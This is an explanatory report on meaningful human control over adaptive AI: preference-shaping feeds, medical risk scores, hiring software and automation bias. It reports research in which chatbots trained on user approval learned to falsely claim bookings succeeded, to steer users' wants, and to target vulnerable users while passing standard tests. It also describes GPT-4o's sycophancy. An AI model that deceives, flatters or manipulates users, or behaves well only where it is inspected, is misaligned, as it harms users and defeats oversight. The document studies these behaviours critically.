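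The assistant needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Perhaps on a free afternoon she would still accept 90 per cent of curt drafts if she liked them, but only half if she had accepted earlier ones because she was busy. If she then accepts five drafts out of ten, that result is about 165 times as likely under the "busy" explanation as under the other. The assistant can therefore learn more from ten well-chosen letters than from a thousand ordinary ones, and it might learn even more by asking her. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, gives a moral example of the same difficulty. One person is honest because lying treats others as mere means, another because honesty makes people happier. They may behave alike for years and act differently only in an unusual case.

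The second inference differs in kind because a normative reason is a fact about the world. The user may sincerely want to send her colleague a two-line reply because she skimmed his letter and missed the news about his job. The assistant has processed the whole letter, including the news, so here the text is better evidence of what she has reason to do than her clicks are. But an assistant that acted on this evidence would replace her judgement with its own assessment of what matters. Whether it should serve her present wishes or the ones she would have on reflection is a central problem for personal assistants. A modest solution in this case is to show her the sentence she missed before she sends the reply.

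Driving research has found similar limits. In simulator experiments reported in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), records of driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking during particular events but could not show whether the tracing condition held, because that depends on what drivers understand and feel responsible for.

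### Reasons that do not settle on one best action

Even complete knowledge of the relevant reasons might not determine what a system should do. Kozlovski calls reasons *underdetermined* when they show neither that one option is better than the others nor that the options are equally good. Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. The two careers can't be measured in a common unit, and often neither is better. They are not equally good either, because then a small rise in lawyers' pay would make law the better choice, and usually it does not.

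Kozlovski argues that existing versions of the tracking condition overlook cases where normative reasons do not settle the choice. Requiring a system to follow only normative reasons does not help in these cases. A moral operational design domain removes some reasons from consideration, but the remaining ones can still leave the choice unsettled. Using the proximity scale to give each reason a value would require someone to invent a unit that may not exist. Kozlovski imagines an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Software could calculate an ideal punishment by assigning weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation, but the precision of the result would be spurious.

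The objection to the proximity scale is only partly fair. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is not an absolute value and that only the order of reasons matters, so their two rules need no unit of measurement. But an order helps only when the conflicting reasons differ in proximity. It cannot help a hospital choose between two patients who need the same organ when the reasons for treating each are of the same general kind.

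Underdetermination also makes a system's choices harder to explain. If software recommends patient A for the transplant because A is younger, the doctor learns one reason for choosing A but not why it outweighed the reasons for choosing B. Perhaps nothing outweighed them. She can check that the recommendation did not rest on an obviously bad reason, but she cannot fully justify it to B's family.

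Kozlovski describes three possible responses and leaves their development to future research. Designers could pick one of several reasonable, precise definitions of "better", but the doctor would then need to know which one they chose. The system could decline to make a recommendation, which would limit its usefulness if such cases are common. Or a person could commit to one option. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that someone who commits to music creates a new reason to pursue it, and that people shape their own lives partly through such commitments.

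Chang's view suggests that some choices should go back to the user even when a system could make them acceptably. If warm and curt replies are both reasonable, the assistant's user can decide what sort of correspondent to be. An assistant that picks the tone for her and then treats her acceptance as evidence of her preference may turn an arbitrary choice into a habit, and may eventually change the reasons it is trying to follow.

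### People whose reasons never reach the system

A system can respond only to reasons that reach it. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that some people's reasons do not reach it because others do not treat those people as credible sources of knowledge. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *epistemic injustice* for a wrong done to someone specifically as a knower. One form occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility, as when a doctor dismisses a woman's report of pain because he thinks women exaggerate. Another occurs when people lack the concepts to describe their experience, as mothers with postpartum depression did before the condition had a name.

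The main example is NarxCare, an American system that gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when they decide whether to supply painkillers. The full list of inputs is not public, but the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva has reported that they include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy. Rural patients make long journeys for ordinary reasons. In one study, a fifth of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for prescriptions had cancer. One woman with endometriosis left hospital without the drugs she needed because of a high score that included medication for her pet.

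Better data could have corrected the error about the pet. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio are more concerned that the woman had no chance to explain. They identify three ways in which patients' reasons get lost:

- Doctors treat patients as objects from which to extract data and do not listen to what they have to say. This is the *objectification constraint*.
- Patients whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve lose confidence in their ability to contribute. This is the *capacity constraint*.
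- Patients who could speak hold back because they expect nobody to take them seriously. This is the *self-silencing constraint*.

Doctors can lose their say as well. They are formally allowed to overrule the score, but a doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks legal liability and even the loss of a licence, so doctors have a strong incentive to follow the score. For this reason, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio doubt that including patients and doctors in design workshops would be enough. The power of managers and regulators also affects whose reasons count.

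Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, asks for better evidence for such charges. On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice involves prejudice. A doctor who ignores a patient because she trusts computers too much is making a mistake, but not necessarily out of prejudice. Giving testimony less weight can also be right. If a thoroughly validated score predicted addiction better than patients and doctors could, it would be reasonable to rely on it. Hummel adds that other goods, such as a patient's health, may sometimes outweigh epistemic justice, so meaningful human control does not always require it.

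Hummel nevertheless accepts that NarxCare is a case of epistemic injustice, because there is evidence that its scores are inaccurate. When researchers compared one of its measures with a standard screening test, the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. These patients knew something relevant that the score missed. Hummel also concedes that demanding evidence can itself silence people, such as patients with fibromyalgia, whose persistent symptoms are not detected by established tests.

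Hummel's objection weakens the charge of injustice more than it weakens the claim about control. If a patient's severe pain makes no difference to what the system and its users do, they have failed to track a relevant reason, whether because of prejudice, haste or a missing field on a form. A more accurate score would not make patients' testimony unnecessary either. It might predict addiction better than patients can, but it would not show how much risk a particular patient is willing to accept for pain relief.

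Patients' silence would do further harm in a system that kept learning from use. Patients who have stopped objecting make no corrections, so their records look like those of patients who agree.

### Knowing in advance what will be relevant

Designers must decide what the system should take into account before they know what situations it will be used in. Kuilman argues that they cannot know all the relevant details in advance. Consulting the people affected helps but does not fully solve this problem, and a list of considerations that was adequate at release becomes less so as the world changes.

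Kuilman connects this to the frame problem, which arose in early research on artificial intelligence. A robot that moves a cup has to update its record of where the cup is. It should not have to confirm that the walls are still the same colour, but programmers found it hard to state in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the broader puzzle of how a system can pick out the few facts that matter now from everything it has stored, when checking each fact for relevance would take far too long.

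An adaptive system can discover that something matters even if its designers did not think of it, but it can only discover patterns in what it records. If the mail assistant stores the length and tone of each letter but not who taught whom, no number of corrections will teach it to write references only for the user's own students. As a remedy, Kuilman proposes letting people contest a system's decisions throughout its life, provided that their objections lead to real changes in it.

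A system can fail in this way even if its overall record is good. Suppose a company's driverless cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. One day, one of them comes up behind police cars that are holding back traffic on a motorway and tries to get around them, without hurting anyone.

The low injury rate would be strong evidence that the cars respond well to one very important reason, avoiding injury. It would show little about whether they respond to police officers, who seldom block a motorway and may do so because of a danger nobody further back can see. The manoeuvre alone would not show what went wrong. The car may have failed to register the patrol cars as a roadblock, which would be a failure to track the facts. Or it may have registered the roadblock but given it too little weight, which would be a failure to track the officers' reasons. Engineers would have to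 correct these faults in different ways.

The officers' signal is also hard to place on the proximity scale. It is an order to stop here and now, which makes it proximal, but its authority comes from a general law.

### Turning reasons into quantities

Suryana has tried to put several people's reasons into a form that a car can use when it plans a route. The test case is a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. To overtake, it must briefly cross into the oncoming lane, which the traffic rules forbid. At each moment the software scores how well the car's behaviour satisfies the reasons of the driver, the cyclist and the lawmaker, with a separate score for each from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully satisfied.

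| Person | Reason | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Getting there efficiently | More than 10 seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | A gap of under 8 metres, especially for more than 5 seconds |
| Lawmaker | Compliance with the rules | Crossing the centre line |

The scores fall exponentially once the car passes a limit. The driver's score stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds of close following and then equals *e*^(−*k*(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the time spent following closely, in seconds, and *k* sets how fast the score falls. The cyclist's score is a safety score multiplied by a comfort score, so a low value for either lowers the total. Suryana based the limits on earlier studies of drivers and cyclists. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the car searches for a new path, and the planning software can temporarily relax its usual ban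 on using the oncoming lane.

Suryana compared this car with an ordinary one in a computer simulation. The ordinary car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. It kept the lawmaker's score high throughout, while the driver's fell to zero and the cyclist's comfort declined. In the other car, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook the cyclist, which briefly lowered the cyclist's and lawmaker's scores. It reached the goal after 18 seconds, with all three scores back at 1.

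Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules would instead have kept the car behind the cyclist, because the traffic law is more distal than the driver's wish to make progress. Suryana's version seems closer to how sensible people drive. In an earlier study by Suryana and colleagues, experts preferred a car that overtook gently and returned promptly to its lane. But the software has no general way to decide when breaking a rule is justified. A low score only triggers a search for another path, and the thresholds do not capture how a driver judges whether it is safe to pass when there is oncoming traffic.

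Another part of the dissertation ranks possible paths by weighting each person's reasons, with an adjustment that discourages the car from ignoring anyone. In simulation, small changes in the weights could switch the car from one path to another. Kozlovski's argument helps explain why this is troubling. If there is no correct way to weigh a cyclist's comfort against a driver's time, the choice of path may depend on a number the designers could reasonably have set differently.

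The scores are also based on typical people, so the driver's score falls after 10 seconds even if this driver is happy to wait, and the cyclist's falls even if this cyclist is relaxed. Suryana suggests that future versions could learn the thresholds from human data. The car would then respond better to the reasons of the people it learned from, but they might not be the people on the road. If the car learns from its own driver, a driver who takes the wheel after six seconds behind every bicycle will teach it to overtake sooner. Cyclists have no controls in the car, so unless the designers find another way to learn what cyclists want, the car will adapt to the driver in ways that make cyclists worse off.

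## When the system shapes the wants it learns from

After a year of reading the mail assistant's curt drafts, its user may come to like curt letters. The assistant would then suit her better than it did in the first month, although it writes exactly as before. A system's behaviour and a person's wants can come to match because the system has changed or because the person has, and measuring only the match does not show which one changed.

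The tracking condition requires a system's behavior to match a person's reasons, and to be different if those reasons were different. A system that shapes its user can still meet this condition. A video feed that has taught someone to enjoy angry political clips would switch to gardening videos if she came to want them, even though each political clip it shows her makes that change in her wants less likely.

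### A program rewarded for what its user does

In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) treat feeds, online shops, games and fitness trackers as cases of one pattern. A program takes an action, such as recommending a video, and receives a reward that depends on what the user does next. The program also learns about the user from her response and uses this information to choose its next action. The designer fixes what counts as a reward, for example a click, while the program learns how users respond.

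In state *s*, the program gives each possible action *a* an expected value:

EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *a*, *s*) · U(*a*, *s*′)

Here *s*′ is a state that might follow, such as the user clicking or leaving, P is the program's estimate of how likely that state is, and U is the reward it would bring. The program picks the action with the highest total. If a click is worth 1 and anything else 0, a video that the user has a 30 per cent chance of clicking scores 0.3 and beats a more useful one that scores 0.2. The sum has no term for the user's benefit, which affects the score only if it makes her more likely to click.

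The user also weighs options by what she thinks they will bring and how much she values it. Burr and colleagues use this to distinguish four ways in which the program can influence her choice:

- *Coercion* removes options or attaches conditions to them, as when a site makes her watch an advert before the film.
- *Deception* gives her a false idea of what an option will bring. Clickbait works this way.
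- *Trading* offers her something she values in return for what the program is after. A news site shows her a relevant article and gets its click.
- *Nudging* exploits predictable habits of mind, for instance by selecting an option in advance, without lying to her, removing options or changing the price.

Nudges can help the person who receives them, as when a tracker reminds her to go to bed at the hour she chose. They can also be powerful when a program tailors them to the individual. Burr and colleagues cite experiments by Matz and colleagues on 3.5 million people, in which adverts matched to someone's personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than other adverts.

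All four act on a single choice. Over a longer period, the program may also change what the user believes or finds rewarding, even if nobody designed it to. Burr and colleagues call these changes *second-order effects* and trace them to feedback loops. Someone who books a holiday no longer needs the booking site, so the exchange ends on its own. But someone who reads a partisan article gets more of them, may shift her views a little, and then clicks on something more extreme. The program records each click as a sign that its model of her has improved, without any record of why she clicked.

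### A feed over ten periods

A small example shows how a feed can serve its user's wants both well and badly at the same time. Suppose a feed shows its user one item in each of ten periods, and each item is either calm or outrageous. A calm item is always worth 6 to her. An outrageous item is worth 5 at first, but each one she sees raises the value of the next by 1, up to 10.

If the feed shows only calm items, she gets 6 ten times, or 60. If it shows only outrage, she gets 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and then 10 five times, or 85. Judged by her wants at each moment, the outrage feed is better. Judged by the wants she started with, each outrage item is worth 5, so the ten come to 50 and the calm feed is better. Judged by the wants she ends up with, each outrage item is worth 10, so the ten come to 100.

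| Wants used as the standard | Only calm items | Only outrage items |
|---|---|---|
| Wants of the moment | 60 | 85 |
| Original wants | 60 | 50 |
| Final wants | 60 | 100 |

Which items the feed chooses depends on how far ahead it plans. After two periods calm leads by 12 to 11, after three the totals are level at 18, and after four outrage leads by 26 to 24. A feed that planned only one period ahead would therefore choose calm items. But recommenders must also experiment to learn what people like. Two experimental outrage items would raise the value of the next one to 7, and from then on even this feed would show only outrage.

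Nobody in this example lies, and the user's clicks always reflect what she wants at the time. If the company surveyed her in the seventh period, she would truthfully say that she prefers outrage.

### Which wants should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a general form. Engineers often describe a decision problem as a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person scores a step. The reward becomes R<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and an action can now change θ as well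 as the state *s*.

Two versions of the same person may then score the same step differently. If no single policy is best according to every version the person could become, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which version's scores count. The feed is ambiguous in this way because the user's view of which items she should see is different before and after the outrage.

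Recommenders that maximise clicks over time in effect judge each outcome by what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos and gives the first one a score of −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further video +100, so converting him scores better overall from the third video onwards. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of wants and cannot go back from the second to the first. A system that maximises reward according to the person's current wants will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best possible without it.

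Using the person's original wants would protect Bob only if the system learned them before he became a conspiracy theorist. If it learned them afterwards, it would keep him one, pulling him back whenever he drifted away. A therapy chatbot that learned a client's wishes on the first day might likewise keep encouraging the unhealthy ways of thinking that led him to seek therapy.

Original wants can even give the system a reason to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and to remain one even though he was miserable.

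Judging a system by a person's final wants has some appeal, since people often judge better in hindsight. But a system that only has to satisfy the person at the end may do anything that achieves this. In Bob's case, this standard favours conversion even if the system plans only one step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them and so can prefer an answer because it flatters them or because they don't notice its mistakes.

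They examine five other standards, each of which also fails somewhere:

| Standard | Idea | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural change | Use the wants the person would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for growth that the system makes possible, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| No influence | Serve the wants of the moment, but never alter their natural course | May permit almost nothing |
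| Short sight | Consider only the next step | Clickbait pays at once and costs the user's trust later |
| Privileged wants | Use one set of wants that someone has picked as correct | Somebody must pick it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unanimous improvement | Act only if every version of the person likes the result at least as well as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

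The last standard is the paper's own proposal, and it doesn't require deciding which influence is legitimate. It is very cautious. If inaction means leaving the calm items in place, showing one outrage item loses the original user a point, so the standard forbids even one.

That seems right for outrage, but the numbers would be the same if the calm item were a familiar pop song and the other a string quartet that grows on the listener. The quartet starts at 5 and rises to 10, and by their original tastes the listener would have preferred ten pop songs. Many people would be glad of a service that changed their taste in this way. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. A new story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable, so the structure alone may not be enough to determine which policy is right. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people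 help friends whose wants are changing without a theory that tells them which influence is right.

### How a want came about

The string quartet and the outrage clip differ, if they do, in how they change a person. Many philosophers hold that the origin of a want affects whether it is really the person's own, and the claim that control has a history condition can be set out in four steps:

1. A user controls a system only if it follows reasons that are the user's own.
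2. A want that manipulation has produced is not the person's own, at least until the person has had a fair chance to examine and accept it.
3. Two people can have exactly the same wants today although only one of them acquired those wants through manipulation.
4. Therefore, whether a user controls a system depends partly on how the user's wants came about.

The first step concerns control by the *user*. Tracking allows the relevant reasons to belong to somebody else, so an outrage feed might be under the control of a company that wants people to keep watching. There could then be meaningful human control of some kind even though the user had none. One could also object that a system should follow the reasons that really count in favour of an action, whatever anyone wants. That helps when a want conflicts with someone's health, but a person's reasons for choosing what to watch in the evening,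 or how warmly to write to friends, depend a good deal on what the person likes.

The second step is the most disputed. Alfred Mele, the philosopher who described the agoraphobic Fred, supports it with a story about two academics. Ann works extremely hard because of values she has developed over her life. Beth is more relaxed, until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, thoroughly approves of doing so. Ann's way of life still seems to be her own, while Beth's seems to be something other people did to her. Only their histories seem to explain this difference, since the two women now have the same values.

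On a rival view associated with Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. This explains why an unwilling addict's craving seems alien to the addict. The view has more trouble with Beth, because the brainwashers gave her both the desire and her approval of it. Its defenders can reply that Beth has become a different sort of person and that her new values are her own, however badly the dean behaved. John Christman's account falls between the two, and its test is whether a person could accept a want as part of the continuing story of her life. This suggests a practical check for the feed. The company could show the user how her taste for outrage rose from 5 to 10 and why the feed kept choosing those clips, and then ask whether she wants to keep that taste.

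One objection to any history condition is that all learning changes what people want. Nobody chooses their first tastes, and parents, teachers and novels shape the later ones. If outside influence meant that a want wasn't a person's own, nobody would have any wants of their own. A feed can't avoid influence by staying neutral, either. Burr and colleagues note that it has to present its options in some order, and that the order affects what people choose.

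One reply distinguishes influences by their means. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. This distinction works well for beliefs but helps less with tastes, which a string quartet or an outrage clip can shape without offering any argument.

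Another reply distinguishes influences by why they continue. A music teacher plays the quartet because she thinks it is worth hearing, and would stop if it made her pupil miserable, whereas the feed shows outrage because outrage raises a count, and would continue even if the user's life got worse. In effect, this reply applies the tracking condition to the influence itself, which must respond to reasons that concern the person it changes. But good intentions can't be enough, because a sincere cult leader might pass this test.

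Requiring openness can rule out the cult leader if he hides his methods, and it suits services that people use to change themselves. Someone who asks an app to broaden her taste in music knows what it is doing and can stop. But permission given at one time may conflict with wishes at another. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger. She gave both instructions openly, so openness doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow.

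Together these replies answer the general objection. A history condition can allow outside influence on a person's wants, provided that the influence was open to her view, gave her a real chance to resist, and would have stopped if it were harming her. The line between acceptable and unacceptable influence remains vague, as does the line between teaching and indoctrination. Wants can also change without a manipulator. Jon Elster retells the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that he never wanted them. A feed that offers only two kinds of clip may narrow a person's wants in the same way, without any deceptive or hidden technique.

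### A device that alters the judge

All these tests rely on the person's judgement, which some devices change directly. Doctors treat severe Parkinson's disease by implanting electrodes that send electrical pulses deep into the brain. In a *closed-loop* version, the device also records brain activity and adjusts the pulses in response. Researchers have tried such devices for depression too.

Suppose a device that treats depression learns its settings from a patient's daily ratings of how she feels. The ratings come from the brain that the device is stimulating. If a stronger current makes her rate everything more highly, including the device, the device will learn to use a stronger current. This can happen even if nobody deceives her and her doctors care only about her health. The current changes her ratings without giving her reasons she could evaluate, and if her doctors ask whether she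 accepts the change, the change will already have affected her answer.

Her new wants may still be her own. Depression also distorts judgement, and a patient who had lost interest in her friends may feel that the treatment has given her back her old self. The original-wants standard would defer to wants shaped by the illness, but her state before treatment has no special claim to be the real one.

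The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a real dilemma of this kind in 2004, involving a stimulator that did not adapt. Stimulation relieved a Dutch patient's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and his doctors could find no setting that relieved the disease without causing mania. They judged him competent to decide only when the stimulator was off. While it was off, he chose to have it turned on and live in a psychiatric hospital rather than be bedridden in a nursing home. The doctors could rely on his decision because switching off the stimulator restored his judgement.

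With depression there may be no such neutral state, but doctors can still compare the patient's answers at different settings. If she scores the weak setting 5 and the strong one 7 while on the weak setting, and 4 and 9 while on the strong one, she prefers the strong setting in both states. That would meet Carroll and colleagues' standard of unanimous improvement. If she instead scores them 5 and 3 while on the weak setting, she prefers whichever setting she is on, as with Bob. A device that constantly adjusts makes even this comparison difficult, because she may never return to the state in which she gave her consent.

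A system could avoid this circularity by learning from something other than its user's opinion. For example, a device for Parkinson's disease could learn from a motion sensor that measures tremor, which does not depend on whether the patient likes the device, but no comparable sensor exists for whether a person's life is going well.

### What training on approval produces

The same circle occurs less directly when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings, because the chatbot can affect those users' mood and beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Researchers call such behaviour *sycophancy*.

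According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

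OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users and rated the answers of a small chatbot that already had safety training. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use in users who would approve and to agree with extreme political opinions.

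In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but a fault they could not see made every booking fail. Users disliked hearing about the fault, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. After another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying, but it learned to avoid bad ratings by changing what users wanted. It talked them out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

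The chatbot also learned to single out users who would reward harmful advice. When they made up only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the therapy setting, it gave them such advice and behaved properly with the rest. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the original model. This is a serious problem for oversight, because an inspector who samples ordinary conversations would probably see nothing wrong. The experiment shows that a system can learn to exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are, since the researchers designed the simulated ones to be exploitable.

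Experiments with people suggest that flattery earns approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, which a company that counted returning users would see as an improvement.

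In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically their own, or act against their own values. A change in behaviour did not count by itself, nor did deferring to advice. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the severe categories, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

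Most of these figures describe risk rather than harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of an action at odds with the user's values in 0.018 per cent. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they saw only single conversations, and a person whose values have shifted may never notice or mention it.

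In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values, often because they said they regretted it, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. Low approval is therefore a warning only when people notice what has happened to them, which they don't when the influence has succeeded.

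Training on human preferences does not necessarily make matters worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it 360 prompts chosen to invite disempowering replies and had it select the best of up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it, so it provided little protection, but it did not show the clear bias found in users' own ratings.

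### How far systems change people's minds

A system with an incentive to change people may not be very good at it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

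Other experiments confirm that open persuasion can be very effective. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

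These findings are fairly reassuring about manipulation. The largest effects came from conversations in which people could see that someone was trying to convince them and could examine the arguments, although large amounts of information may be hard to check. People can also decline such conversations, which is why Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the strong effects measured in studies have appeared outside them.

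The eight-week experiment is less informative about feeds and flattery. Its designers chose one policy in advance and had the chatbot argue against what people believed. A system that learns from approval can try many subjects, keep whatever works on a particular person, and push that person further the way they already lean. The experiment also measured an opinion about a policy rather than a taste or a habit, and people may hold such an opinion for reasons they can state.

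To find out whether a feed changes what people want, a company could keep a random group of users on a version that does not adapt. After a year, it could ask both groups what they like to watch and what they would like to be watching. The difference between their answers would be an estimate of how much the adaptive feed had changed what its users would otherwise have wanted. It would not show whether the change was legitimate, because legitimate influences, such as a year of listening to string quartets, also change what people want.

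## What people must be able to understand and do

Controlling software takes knowledge, attention, skill, time and the authority to act. Someone whose wants are entirely her own may still fail to control the software she uses because she does not know what it can do, has stopped paying attention or can no longer spot its mistakes. A system that keeps learning can reduce its users' knowledge, attention and skill without changing their formal authority.

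### Four properties and a hiring program

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that designers can work on. One of its test cases is a company that uses software for the first round of hiring, hoping to save money and hire a more diverse staff. Candidates record video answers to set questions, and the software uses their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to score them for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It learned to do this from interviews with the company's current staff and from their annual reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists those who reach it. Candidates never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation of them.

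A system that adapts to its users needs a *moral operational design domain*, a set of stated moral limits on its operation. Such limits could, for example, keep a self-driving car off lawns. The term extends "operational design domain", which car engineers use for the roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. In hiring, the domain should include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the candidates' interest in deciding how to present themselves. These aims can conflict, so a person has to judge when to depart from the stated limits. People may also decide that software should not do this task at all.

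The people and the software also need *compatible representations* of the task and of each other's abilities. In hiring, these representations must match above all on what counts as competence. A mismatch is likely, because software trained on reviews of existing staff may favour applicants who resemble those staff, while the employer wants more variety.

The people involved must have the *ability and authority* to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from Flemisch and colleagues that ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility. A manager with the final say has more authority than ability if they merely sign the software's list or receive the assessments only after the selection is over.

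Finally, *explicit links* must connect what the system does to people who know they are responsible for it. Whoever sets the pass mark should understand at the time that they will answer for its effects. Someone who later investigates a rejection should be able to find the human decisions that led to it, which requires good records.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each of the four properties as a matter of degree. Meaningful human control requires at least some of each, but having all four may not be enough.

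Suppose the hiring software now retrains every month on the managers' latest decisions and on reviews of the people they hired. The company's written statement of the moral domain stays the same, but the software may begin to operate outside it, for instance by marking down candidates with a regional accent that was rare among last year's recruits. The managers' understanding of how the software assesses candidates goes out of date. They keep their authority but lose some of their ability, because they know less about the software and get less practice at judging candidates. A candidate who complains may have been rejected by a version that has since been replaced, so the company can trace the rejection only if it has kept every version and the data used to train it.

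Adaptation disrupts the representations most directly, and this causes much of the other damage. A manager who knew about the accent's effect could correct it. But managers could not find the problem in the software's data, because rejected candidates never receive an annual review. And if managers approve the list without reading it, the software learns from its own choices as if they were the managers' judgements.

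### Watching a machine that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate factories and power stations because they consider human operators unreliable. The designers then leave the remaining operators with the tasks they could not automate, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Stepping in when needed requires practised skill, and automation has removed most of the practice. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. The people who replace an automated plant's first operators also lack their predecessors' years of experience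 running it by hand.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. A manager may invite a weak candidate to interview because the software gave them a high score, or overlook a strong one because the software left them off the list. The second mistake is harder to discover because nobody meets the missing candidate.

Even a diligent person can develop automation bias when software is rarely wrong. Suppose a manager needs ten minutes to check each of the software's decisions. If one decision in 20 is wrong, she finds a mistake about every 200 minutes. If the software improves until only one in 100 is wrong, she finds one about every 17 hours. Few employers would give her that much time, and after a few weeks without finding anything she would probably stop looking carefully. Some critics conclude from such limits that meaningful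 control over highly automated systems is impossible.

People have less reason to rely on a system's past record when the system adapts. If hiring software has been retrained 24 times in two years, earlier versions made many of its good decisions.

### A picture that goes out of date

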